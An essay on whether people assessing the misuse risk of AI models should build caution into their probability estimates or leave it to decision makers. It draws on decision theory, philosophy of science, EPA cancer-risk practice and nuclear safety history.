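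The staffing calculation applies here too, except that the outcome can only be 0 or 1. It also sets the threshold for action, because whether the developer adds safeguards depends on the verdict. A conservative verdict can therefore be correct even when a conservative probability would not be.

The verdict can mislead people who use it as evidence of a model's capability. If assessors declare ten models over the threshold because they see a 10% chance that each has reached it, about nine will not have reached it. A regulator who reads "yes" as "probably" will think these models far more capable than the assessors do, and may add further caution. The developer can prevent this by publishing the 10% estimate beside the verdict.

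The wording of a threshold affects how far assessors should raise their estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading developers' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's describes a consequence, "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting this one. Anterola and colleagues found no cyber threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 policy.

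An assessor applying OpenAI's wording has to answer a factual question and, if the answer must be yes or no, allow for the consequences of error somewhere. Google DeepMind's wording already includes those consequences. Expected harm is the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does, so it already accounts for a small chance of a terrible outcome. An assessor who calculates it and then leans towards "yes" because the harm would be terrible has counted the severity twice. Double counting can also happen under a capability threshold if the policy's writers deliberately set it below the level they thought dangerous.

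Yes-or-no verdicts also serve users with very low thresholds badly. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain or snow would fall in a day. Only users with a C/L between about 0.2 and 0.6 gained anything from them. Other users would have done as well by always or never taking the precaution. Every user gained more from probabilities, which also helped a much wider range of users. Anyone deciding about catastrophic misuse is likely to have a threshold far below 0.2.

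### Why the best estimate must be a mean

Assessors are usually unsure of the probability of an attack. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the model would help attackers little, making the chance of an attack 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it would help them a lot, making the chance 2.2%. Their median estimate is 0.1%, because that figure is much more likely. Their mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.2% = 0.31%.

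Of 1,000 models in this position, about 900 would be of little help and would lead to roughly one attack between them. The other 100 would lead to about two. The total is about three attacks, so the calibrated estimate for each model is 0.31%, and an assessor who gives the median understates the risk by a factor of three.

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) proves the general rule, using nuclear power plant failures as his example. Someone who is unsure of a probability, and can't learn more before deciding, must use the mean of the possible values to be logically consistent. He rejects the median, which some analysts had recommended. He also shows how much a single failure can change the estimate. For example, if a family of similar AI models all had the same unknown probability of being used in an attack, either 0.1% or 2.2%, an attack using one of them would make the higher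 value much more likely and raise the estimate for the next model from 0.31% to about 1.6%.

Analysts often describe uncertain risks with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that could be several times higher or several times lower than expected. Its mean is

median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm. With a median of 0.1% and σ = 1.5, the mean is 0.1% × e^1.125, or about 0.31%. There is a 90% chance that the risk lies between about 0.008% and 1.2%. Most of that range in percentage points is above the median, which pulls the mean up.

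Whether assessors use the median or the mean can determine the decision. For the biology model, safeguards were worth their cost above 2 in 1,000, and the assessors' best estimate was 1 in 1,000. If that figure had been the median of this lognormal distribution, the mean would have been 3.1 in 1,000, and the developer should have installed the safeguards. Calibration requires using the mean, so the increase of about 200% would not have been an added margin of caution.

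Greater uncertainty can therefore raise a best estimate without any deliberate bias towards caution. If the median stays at 0.1% and σ rises from 1.5 to 2, the mean rises to 0.74%. Supporters of conservative assessment are right that thin evidence can justify a higher estimate, but only when the possible values extend further upwards than downwards, and the estimate should rise only as much as the mean does.

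*Operational Reactor Safety*, a set of MIT lecture notes, puts the mean at around the 70th to 80th percentile in typical studies of reactor risk, similar to the 77th percentile in the lognormal example. Means also have a practical advantage, because they can be added. *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018), from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes adding the mean risks from different hazards as "mathematically correct". If criminals could use a model in two separate ways, each with the lognormal risk above, the best estimate of the total risk would be about 0.62%. Adding the medians would give 0.2%, which is below even the median of the total.

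The loss in the C/L formula must be a mean too. Suppose 99% of successful attacks on the water company would cost $100 million and 1% would spread to other utilities and cost $10.1 billion. The mean loss is then $200 million, so a developer who used the typical loss of $100 million would set its threshold at 1% instead of 0.5%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that damage per attack probably follows this pattern, with rare catastrophes making up much of the expected harm. It adds that asking experts to allow for such extremes makes their task harder and may make their answers worse. The mean is still the right figure to use, but it depends heavily on the outcomes that assessors know least about.

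### When the assumptions fail

So far we have assumed that assessors are honest, that managers use the estimate sensibly, and that everyone agrees how bad an attack would be, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

**Honesty.** Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, treats the match between what forecasters believe and what they report as one kind of quality, separate from accuracy and usefulness. Suppose the assessors believe the chance of an attack on the water company is 1% but, under pressure to release the model, report 0.2%. The developer then skips $1 million of safeguards that would have averted an expected $2 million of damage. Managers who know that their assessors divide by five can correct the bias by multiplying by five. Managers who only suspect it can lower the threshold for buying safeguards, but they will overspend whenever the assessors are telling the truth.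 The Brier score helps little here because it barely penalizes misstatements of such small probabilities.

The managers might count only the damage that their own company would have to pay for. If that is $20 million of the $200 million, they will adopt the safeguards only when the estimated risk is above 5%. Assessors who believe the risk is 1% know that the safeguards are worth having for society as a whole, but they would have to report more than 5% to get them. A padded estimate then leads to a better decision than an honest one, but only if the assessors have guessed the managers' threshold correctly, and only while that threshold stays too high. If a court later makes the developer liable for all the damage, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and assessors who still multiply their estimates by more than five will trigger safeguards at a true risk of less than 0.1%.

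Few people will put a price on thousands of deaths, but Richardson describes a method that needs only their preferences. The decision-maker names the best outcome (no precaution and no attack) and the worst (no precaution and an attack), then compares taking the precaution with a gamble between those two outcomes. Their action threshold is the chance of the worst outcome at which they have no preference between the two options. Someone who dreads a huge loss more than the expected loss would justify will have a lower threshold, but this too leaves the estimate unchanged.

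A rough range for the loss is often enough to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. If an attack would cost somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion, the threshold for a $1 million precaution is between 0.1% and 1%. The precaution is worth taking if the estimated probability of an attack is 2%, and not if it is 0.05%. Only estimates between 0.1% and 1% require a closer look at the loss.

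The hardest case is when nobody can settle on the probability either. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate expected harm for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Some theorists doubt that a rational person must always have a single probability in mind. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2018) introduces the problem with two urns of black and white balls. You know that half the balls in one urn are black, but you know nothing about the mix in the other. Many people would rather bet on the urn whose mix they know, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing black from the other urn can explain that preference.

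Someone who accepts this view might say only that the chance of an attack lies between 0.05% and 1%, and prepare for the top of the range. With a threshold of 0.5%, they would install the safeguards, whereas someone with a mean estimate of 0.31% would not. This is a coherent reason for more caution than C/L alone would justify. But the assessors can report the whole range and let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give its upper end.

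## Who should apply the caution, the assessor or the decision maker?

In decision theory, whoever decides about the safeguards applies the caution when setting the threshold for action. This assumes that assessors can estimate a danger without judging how bad a mistake would be, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s. Critics of this assumption are right about some of the choices that go into an estimate, but those choices rarely justify raising the final number. Distrust of the decision maker is a better reason to raise it, but even then raising it helps little, because people who expect inflated estimates discount them.

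### The case for keeping the two jobs apart

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no live virus in a sample, so the whole batch is probably but not certainly safe. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability might be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe" may fail one of them. If the scientist applied the child's stricter standard to both, the vet would throw away usable vaccine. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

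US regulators adopted a similar division of labour in the 1980s. Congress had asked for a study after disputes over the evidence on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other hazards. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), separated risk assessment (the scientific work of estimating a danger) from risk management (the policy choice of what to do about it). The EPA, the US environmental regulator, had already recommended analysing health data on pesticides separately from the economic effects, and says it still follows the 1983 principles.

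The report separated the tasks but did not call for separate organisations. It recommended "no radical changes" in who performed assessments, because the committee thought the basic problem was incomplete data. One agency could therefore do both jobs, as long as it kept its scientific findings distinct from its policy choices.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) adds the democratic argument that voters choose the people who set society's goals but do not elect the experts. Betz also thinks that scientists can leave value judgements to others even when they have no precise probability. They can report a range, show the results of several models, or say what follows if the reader accepts a certain chance of error. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors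 say only that a process is poorly understood, and they give a full probability distribution only at the highest.

### Does reporting a probability avoid the value judgement?

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. The core of his argument, which Jeffrey quotes, is that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. How much they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a factory can accept a batch of roller-skate bearings on evidence that would be too weak for a batch of vaccine.

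Rudner is right that an assessor who must declare whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has to know how bad each kind of error would be. He also argued that reporting a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because to report a probability of 0.2% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.2%, and someone must decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that the objection was serious for his own view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence leads to a probability.

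The stakes do matter when assessors decide when to stop gathering evidence. In the water-company case, the safeguards cost $1 million, the possible damage is $200 million, and the estimate is 0.2%, below the action threshold of 0.5%. Another month of tests would cost $50,000. The assessors think the tests have a 10% chance of raising their estimate to 1.5% and a 90% chance of lowering it to about 0.06%. At 1.5%, the safeguards would avert an expected loss of $3 million, for a net gain of $2 million. The tests are therefore worth 10% of $2 million, or $200,000, and the developer should run them. If an attack would do only $80 million of damage, the tests would be worth $20,000, and the developer should skip them.

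So the stakes affect how long to keep testing but not what to report in the meantime, because the two possible results average out at the current 0.2%. If the assessors expected further tests to raise the estimate on average, they should have raised it already, as a bias correction.

### Choices of data and method

The philosopher Heather Douglas extends Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make before they report anything. Betz summarises her main example, research on whether dioxins (toxic industrial by-products) cause cancer. Researchers have to set a level of statistical significance and interpret ambiguous data. They also have to choose between a model in which dioxins are harmless below a certain dose and one in which the risk is proportional to the dose. Underestimating the risk exposes the public to a poison, and overestimating it shuts down useful industry. Since the evidence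 doesn't settle these choices, Douglas thinks scientists have a moral responsibility to consider the consequences of error.

Suppose 100 units of a chemical cause cancer in 10% of laboratory animals, and people respond in the same way but receive 0.1 units. If risk is proportional to dose, their risk is 1 in 10,000. If doses below one unit are harmless, their risk is zero. A scientist who has to pick one model might reasonably pick the proportional one for safety. But a scientist who thinks the two equally likely can report a best estimate of 1 in 20,000, along with each model's result.

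Betz recommends showing alternatives in this way, but it works only for a few choices at a time. The assessors of a biology model decide, among other things, which tasks to include, how long to let testers try, and whether a half-right plan counts as a success. Twenty such choices with two options each allow more than a million versions of the assessment. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* makes a related criticism.

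The 2023 essay calls the strict separation a "façade", because there is almost always a reasonable technical case for another method, and a party with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to make it.

Douglas's argument therefore holds for choices that assessors can't report one by one. It shows that somebody's values may affect an estimate, but not that assessors should err towards overestimating danger at every step. They could choose whichever method they expect to be most accurate, and ask the decision maker to approve the most important conventions before the results are known.

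Douglas also anticipated the reply that scientists should simply state their uncertainty. Such a statement can itself be wrong, and she considers it a moral decision to accept it as accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns". But a claim this weak may be useless, such as "the chance of an attack this year is between 0% and 100%". A range of 0.05% to 1% is more informative, but if the threshold for action is 0.5%, it doesn't settle whether to act. To narrow the range, assessors must accept a greater chance of being wrong.

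The decision maker can choose that chance, for example by asking for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes a broader version, in which advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. An AI assessor could set out one package for a developer that wants the lowest expected cost, and another for a developer that would pay much more to avoid mass deaths.

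### Turning a belief into a word

Many reports use a fixed scale instead of a number. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by considering the form in which scientists must report. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, quote a passage in which a scientist has to choose between "medium" and "high" confidence. Steele argues that the scientist must guess which policy each word would lead to and consider how good or bad the results would be.

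Blessenohl and Sarikaya prefer a different rule, under which an adviser says whatever will bring the policy-maker's beliefs closest to what the adviser believes is true. To follow it, the adviser must know how people interpret words, but doesn't need a view about which policy is best.

The most accurate report does not always lead to the best decision. Suppose assessors think there is a 12% chance that a model has reached a capability threshold, but they must report this chance as "low" or "medium". Their managers take "low" to mean about 3% and "medium" to mean about 30%. "Low" is closer to what the assessors believe. But if safeguards are worth having whenever the chance is above 5%, managers who read "low" will wrongly leave them out, while managers who read "medium" will rightly include them. Steele is right that this scale forces a value judgement on the assessors, but they could avoid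 it if they were allowed to report "12%".

### Should precaution guide beliefs or actions?

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes "conservative" predictions from "conservative" decisions. A careful decision maker would prepare for AI to have large effects, even though predicting modest ones may sound careful. Bensinger quotes an example about a toll bridge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. A careful revenue forecast would assume that half as many people as expected will use the bridge, while a careful engineering plan would assume ten times as many. A traffic forecaster who built either margin into the estimate would mislead the people who needed the other.

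A reader who replied to Bensinger gave the example of face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people, including epidemiologists, said there was no good evidence that masks worked, and did not suggest wearing them anyway. Suppose a mask costs $1 and, if masks work, averts $20 of expected harm. Leaving aside shortages, it is worth wearing if there is more than a 5% chance that masks work. Someone who finds the evidence poor might still put that chance at 20%. These experts may have been right not to claim that masks worked, but the same standard of proof was wrong for deciding whether to wear one.

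The precautionary principle is normally a rule about action. In one common version, people should take precautions against a threat to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The philosopher Martin Peterson rejects it as a decision rule, but in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* he defends it as a guide to belief.

His case against the decision rule rests on a theorem, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out. It covers decisions where people can rank outcomes as more or less likely but can't put numbers on them. Peterson starts from a weak form of the principle. If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the outcomes are equally bad and the risk isn't negligible. He proves that this rule contradicts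 three other requirements taken together:

- A person's preferences must put all the acts in a consistent order.
- Nobody should prefer an act if another does at least as well whatever happens.
- If the odds of the ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its premises. The theorem requires a full list of possible outcomes, but some supporters of precaution think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list, as with the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. The third requirement assumes that people can trade fatal outcomes against ordinary ones, which the principle is meant to rule out. Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson's weak form misrepresents the principle, because that form considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

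Even if the theorem holds, it is not an argument against a low action threshold. A developer that weighs the cost of safeguards against the expected loss will accept a slightly higher risk of death for a large enough saving, so it isn't following Peterson's rule.

Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, examines Peterson's view of what decision makers should believe when experts disagree. Peterson prefers false positives to missed dangers, and wants decision makers to consider every expert's view, not only the most influential. He allows them to believe a claim if at least some experts believe it. He avoids averaging the experts' probabilities because an average can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Elkin objects that a decision maker who picks one side ignores the evidence on the other, and proposes keeping every expert's probability.

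Elkin mentions a cautious rule, which is to choose the act with the best worst case. If one assessor puts the chance of the water-company attack at 0.1% and another at 0.9%, a decision maker who follows this rule acts on the 0.9% and installs the safeguards, and neither assessor has to exaggerate. Jeffrey thought a related worst-case rule was too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as a malevolent opponent. He accepted, though, that such extreme caution is sometimes wise.

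A more recent defence of precautionary belief also leaves the probability unchanged. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, argues that the stakes can change how much evidence a lawmaking body needs before it believes something. He uses an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose. On a Friday, a man says he knows his bank will be open tomorrow, because he remembers it being open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When a large cheque will bounce unless he pays money in by Monday, he says he doesn't know and goes to check, although he is just as confident as before. The higher stakes change whether he will say he knows, but they would not change the probability he gave if someone asked for one.

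### When the decision maker is the problem

Leaving the caution to decision makers assumes that they respond sensibly to a probability. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, and many people took this to mean that Trump would lose. Managers may be even more likely to dismiss a 0.6% chance of a cyberattack, unless the assessors point out that the safeguards pay for themselves if the chance is above 0.5%.

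Such a reminder won't help if the managers understand the risk and have an interest in ignoring it. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* describes how Britain's agriculture ministry ignored some warnings about BSE ("mad cow disease"), largely because it was responsible for both safety and the welfare of the farming industry. A higher risk estimate might have forced the ministry to act, but the ministry might also have attacked the estimate as exaggerated. Moving the decision to a body with no duty to farmers would have dealt with the conflict of interest directly.

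The democratic argument for leaving caution to the decision maker is weaker when an AI developer employs the assessors, sets the thresholds and sells the model, as is often the case. Blessenohl and Sarikaya object to advisers who let their moral views shape their factual claims, because lawmakers can reject a campaigner's values but can't do without scientific information. Their argument concerns policy-makers in a democracy, whereas the public did not elect the developer's managers and has no obvious reason to defer to their view of how much a disaster matters. But the public didn't elect the assessors either, so the democratic argument favours letting a legislature or regulator set the threshold rather than letting the developer's staff adjust the estimate.

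Supporters of conservative assessment hope that a developer's managers will find it harder to remove caution from an estimate than from a decision. This is plausible when the assessors work for someone else. If they work for the developer, managers can press them for a smaller margin, and outsiders who have never seen the best estimate won't notice. A developer that publishes its best estimate and its threshold separately can still weaken the threshold, but only in public. Where nothing is public and the managers won't change their minds, a padded estimate may be the only protection the assessors can offer, and it works only if the managers believe it.

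### Why padding invites discounting

Economists study this problem as strategic communication. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an adviser knows something that a decision maker doesn't, and can say anything without penalty. The decision maker knows that their aims differ somewhat and allows for it, so the further apart the aims are, the less detail the adviser can credibly convey.

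Suppose a developer has ten models. The assessors believe that three of them each have a 1% chance of leading to an attack, and that the other seven each have a 0.2% chance. The managers want safeguards on any model with a risk above 0.5%, but the assessors would set the threshold at 0.1%. If the assessors report honestly, the managers will protect only the three riskier models. If the assessors report 1% for all ten and the managers believe them, all ten will get safeguards.

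But suppose the managers know what the assessors want, and roughly how many risky models to expect. They will realise that they can no longer use a report of "1%" to tell which models are riskier. The average risk is (3 × 1% + 7 × 0.2%)/10 = 0.44%, which is below their threshold, so they protect none. By trying to protect all ten models, the assessors have lost the safeguards on the three that everyone would have agreed to protect.

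Padding doesn't always fail this way. With four riskier models instead of three, the average would be 0.52%, and the managers would protect all ten. The assessors would then get what they wanted, but each decision would depend on the average across models rather than on the model being assessed.

Discounting also hurts honest assessors. If managers have learned to divide every estimate by three, an assessor who truthfully reports 0.6% leaves them believing 0.2%, and they skip safeguards they would want at 0.6%. To be understood, the assessor has to report 1.8%. Under Blessenohl and Sarikaya's rule, advisers should make the listener's beliefs accurate. This seems to favor reporting 1.8%, and they acknowledge that their rule can appear to require lies. Once all assessors triple their estimates and all managers divide by three, the padding adds no caution, but nobody can safely stop unless the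 others do too.

Assessors could declare the factor they used, so that managers could recover the best estimate and decide for themselves how much of the margin to keep. Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that policy-makers could undo a bias less simple than a single factor, even if advisers disclosed their values, because values can affect a claim in many ways and policy-makers are not experts in the subject.

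The model assumes that the decision maker can't check what the adviser says. Outside reviewers who see the test results and repeat the calculations make exaggeration riskier and give managers less reason to discount an honest warning. Managers can also check how accurate the same assessors are on forecasts that are easier to test, such as how many laboratory-planning tasks skilled users will complete with the next AI model.

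## What happened in fields that built margins into their estimates?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has built caution into its estimates of cancer risk for about forty years, and experts still disagree about how much caution it has added. Nuclear regulators also started with cautious calculations, but later moved much of the caution out of them. Insurers in the European Union have to report a best estimate and a margin separately.

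### How the EPA estimates cancer risk

To predict how many cancers a factory's emissions will cause, the EPA estimates how much of a chemical the factory releases, how much of it people take in, and how much cancer each unit causes. Data are missing at every step, so assessors fill the gaps with default assumptions, which are standard choices they use until they have something better. Under its 1986 guidelines, the agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk, not a best estimate.

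That year Nichols and Zeckhauser went through the assumptions in *The Perils of Prudence*. The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It calculated the "maximum individual risk" for somebody who was born at the most polluted spot, stayed there for life and never went indoors. It converted doses from mice to people by the body's surface area instead of its weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. It counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones, and used results from the most sensitive animals.

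The most important assumption was the cautious one from the dioxin debate, that risk stays proportional to dose even at the small doses the public receives. Other models often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times lower, and no experiment could show which model was right.

### How margins multiply

The effects of conservative choices multiply, even when each choice seems reasonable. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if assessors double each of five independent factors, their estimate will be 32 times the expected risk.

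The same thing happens with percentiles. Suppose a risk is the product of four independent factors, each lognormally distributed with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1. Each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding e^1.645, or about 5.18. An assessor who wants only a 5% chance of understating the risk might use 5.18 for all four, which gives 5.18⁴, or about 720.

But all four factors are very unlikely to be so high at once. The variances of their logarithms add up to 4, so the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 2.

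| Figure for the product | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1⁴ | 1 |
| Mean (the best estimate) | e^(2²/2) | 7.4 |
| True 95th percentile | e^(1.645 × 2) | 27 |
| Four 95th percentiles multiplied | 5.18⁴ | 720 |

The assessor's figure is about 27 times the true 95th percentile and nearly 100 times the best estimate. The chance that it understates the risk is about 1 in 2,000, not the intended 1 in 20. Multiplying means doesn't cause this problem. Each of the four factors has a mean of 1.65, and multiplying these gives the correct overall mean of 7.4.

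Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that this had happened in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The EPA had decided that the remaining cancer risk should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed should face a higher risk than the goal. Its instructions to assessors combined so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups had to meet a much stricter standard. Burmaster and Harris objected that the method went well beyond the agency's chosen level of caution, not to that level itself.

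In a staff paper, the EPA (2004) accepted the critics' arithmetic for factors that all vary equally, but said that real factors rarely do. Suppose the concentration of a chemical in the soil has a log standard deviation of 2, while three other factors, such as body weight, have log standard deviations of only 0.1. Setting all four at their 95th percentiles gives 44, not far above the true 95th percentile of 27. Superfund assessors generally start from the mean concentration and set only some of the other factors high. With the mean concentration and the other three factors at their 95th percentiles, the result is about 12, which is close to the 89th percentile. (In practice they use an upper confidence limit on the mean, which adds more caution when they have few soil samples.)

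So a list of cautious assumptions doesn't show how cautious the final estimate is. To find that out, analysts have to work out the distribution of the result, and they can then read off its mean or 95th percentile directly.

### Did caution distort priorities?

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that the EPA overstated the risks of some chemicals more than others, and overstated them most where scientists knew least. If it had overstated every risk by the same factor, the ranking of risks would still have been correct.

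They give an example with two chemicals. Chemical A gives cancer to 1 in 10,000 exposed people each year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it gives cancer to 1 in 1,000. A regulator who compares upper bounds will ban B and leave people exposed to A. But the expected risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. Among a million people, banning B would lead to 100 cancers a year, while banning A instead would lead to an expected 50.

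In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead content of petrol sharply, and critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the danger from benzene by studying heavily exposed workers, extrapolating to doses more than 1,000 times lower, and applying the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had observed near current levels of exposure. Its estimate of lead-related deaths from heart disease and strokes covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from that group.

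A direct comparison therefore made benzene look worse relative to lead than it was. The EPA still made the right decision, because even the inflated estimate for benzene emissions from service stations was under four cancers a year, while cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. The example shows only that uneven caution could mislead a regulator. Nichols and Zeckhauser relied on a review for evidence of actual harm. It found that cancer regulations tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations.

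### A divided committee

In 1994 a National Research Council committee reviewed the EPA's methods. It could not agree on how cautious the default assumptions should be, so its report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, included an appendix from each side.

Finkel (1994) argued for caution in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a National Research Council report. He saw little evidence that the EPA's risk estimates were much higher than a 95th or 99th percentile, the levels statisticians conventionally use. Some of the agency's assumptions were neutral and others understated the risk, and the few available comparisons with real observations did not suggest large exaggerations. The EPA's 2004 staff paper credits this conclusion to the National Research Council, but the wording comes from Finkel's appendix, which the full committee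 did not adopt. Nobody could settle the question directly, because a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 is too small to detect in most populations.

Finkel also challenged the idea that a high percentile must be far above the best estimate. If a risk could easily be ten times higher or lower than its median, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times. For an even more uncertain risk, the 95th percentile can be lower than the mean. Multiplying several such percentiles would then make the result less conservative with each step.

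This is correct, but it applies only to very uncertain factors. For a lognormal factor, the 95th percentile falls below the mean once the log standard deviation passes 3.29, at which point a value 27 times higher or lower than the median would be unremarkable. The four factors in the table are far less uncertain than that, so the 720 remains a gross overestimate. But the cancer-causing strength of a chemical can be that uncertain. Finkel cites a finding that chance variation in a typical animal experiment can leave a 90% range spanning five orders of magnitude. If that uncertainty is lognormal, its log standard deviation is about 3.5, and an assessor who used the 95th percentile would be slightly below the mean. Critics of compounding therefore have a stronger case about exposure than about how strongly a chemical causes cancer.

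Finkel's best argument for having assessors add the caution is that managers often don't know what they need protection from. A manager who sees only a central estimate, and multiplies it by a standard safety factor, will demand too much protection from well-understood chemicals and too little from poorly understood ones. Finkel would have assessors choose the most cautious model that scientists find plausible, and then report the uncertainty within it. If they always used the same percentile of that uncertainty, the margin would shrink as knowledge improved.

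The opposing appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepted cautious defaults where there were no data. It objected to Finkel's requirement that a default be replaced only when scientists agreed that the new model was itself at the cautious end of what was plausible. Such a requirement might delay revisions like the one for formaldehyde. Under the default, the upper bound on the cancer risk from air containing one part per million was 1.6%. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the tissues of rats lowered it to 0.28%, and those in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, almost 50 times below the original figure.

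The two appendices differed less on reporting than on defaults. Both recommended that assessors give a range or distribution instead of one number, and that they not report only the average when one theory implies a serious risk and a rival theory implies none. A manager who knows about both theories can see that an experiment to decide between them might be worth waiting for. Finkel would have kept the cautious theory as the official basis until scientists agreed to drop it, while his opponents would have given the manager both theories and the probability of each.

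Finkel conceded part of the critics' case about priorities. He suggested that the EPA keep the level of caution roughly constant across assessments and also produce central estimates for ranking risks.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump took up the critics' complaint in a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells federal agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The order doesn't define "overly precautionary", and the second exception could cover many cases. The first exception matters too, because some environmental laws require caution. The Clean Air Act, for instance, calls for "an ample margin of safety".

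The order also requires staff to say how likely their assumptions are and how uncertainty carries through their models, which both sides in 1994 would have welcomed. Opponents worry more about who will enforce the order. *Fool's gold*, a 2025 editorial in *Science*, warned that it lets political appointees override government scientists' conclusions.

In April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator applied the order to chemicals in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He criticised the agency's central programme for judging how toxic chemicals are for stacking one conservative assumption on another. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals need to sterilise equipment. Critics had complained that the programme's toxicity value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. But the two sources of caution that Fotouhi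 quantified, the choice of model and the use of an upper confidence limit, accounted for a factor of five at most.

Fotouhi moved assessment to the offices that write the regulations, so that each could choose assumptions to suit its own laws. This brought assessment closer to the regulatory decision, whereas the 1983 report had recommended keeping the two distinct. An office that wanted weaker rules could now choose less cautious assumptions before anyone had seen an estimate.

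An early test came in December 2025, when the EPA (2025) cited the order in asking for comments on a revised calculation of formaldehyde's risks. OEHHA (2026), California's office for assessing health hazards, objected that the revision left out the usual estimate of cancer risk at low doses and an allowance for differences between people, and that no new science justified the changes. If OEHHA is right, the EPA lowered its risk estimate by changing its assumptions, without the kind of measurement that lowered the estimate in the 1994 example.

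Some critics think other EPA estimates are too low. UCSF PRHE (2025), a research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that the agency treats a chemical's risk as negligible below a supposedly safe level. An agency can therefore be conservative about one kind of harm and overlook another, as happened with benzene and lead.

### Nuclear safety

Early nuclear regulators listed accidents that a reactor had to withstand, such as the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe, and required designers to show that it would, under pessimistic assumptions. They believed that physical barriers would contain the radioactivity even in the worst case, and they did not estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely,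 and they needed probabilities to do so.

The first full attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. Its analysts traced how accidents could develop and assigned a probability to each step. For example, if a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails after one leak in 100, that sequence will damage the core about once in 100,000 years. Adding up the risks from all the sequences gives the total risk, and comparing them shows which contribute most.

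WASH-1400 found that small leaks and ordinary malfunctions contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. Reviewers criticised it for understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400's ranking of the dangers was useful even though its probabilities were unreliable. Pessimistic rules about one dramatic accident had drawn attention away from more likely ones, and Nichols and Zeckhauser later made a similar point about cancer.

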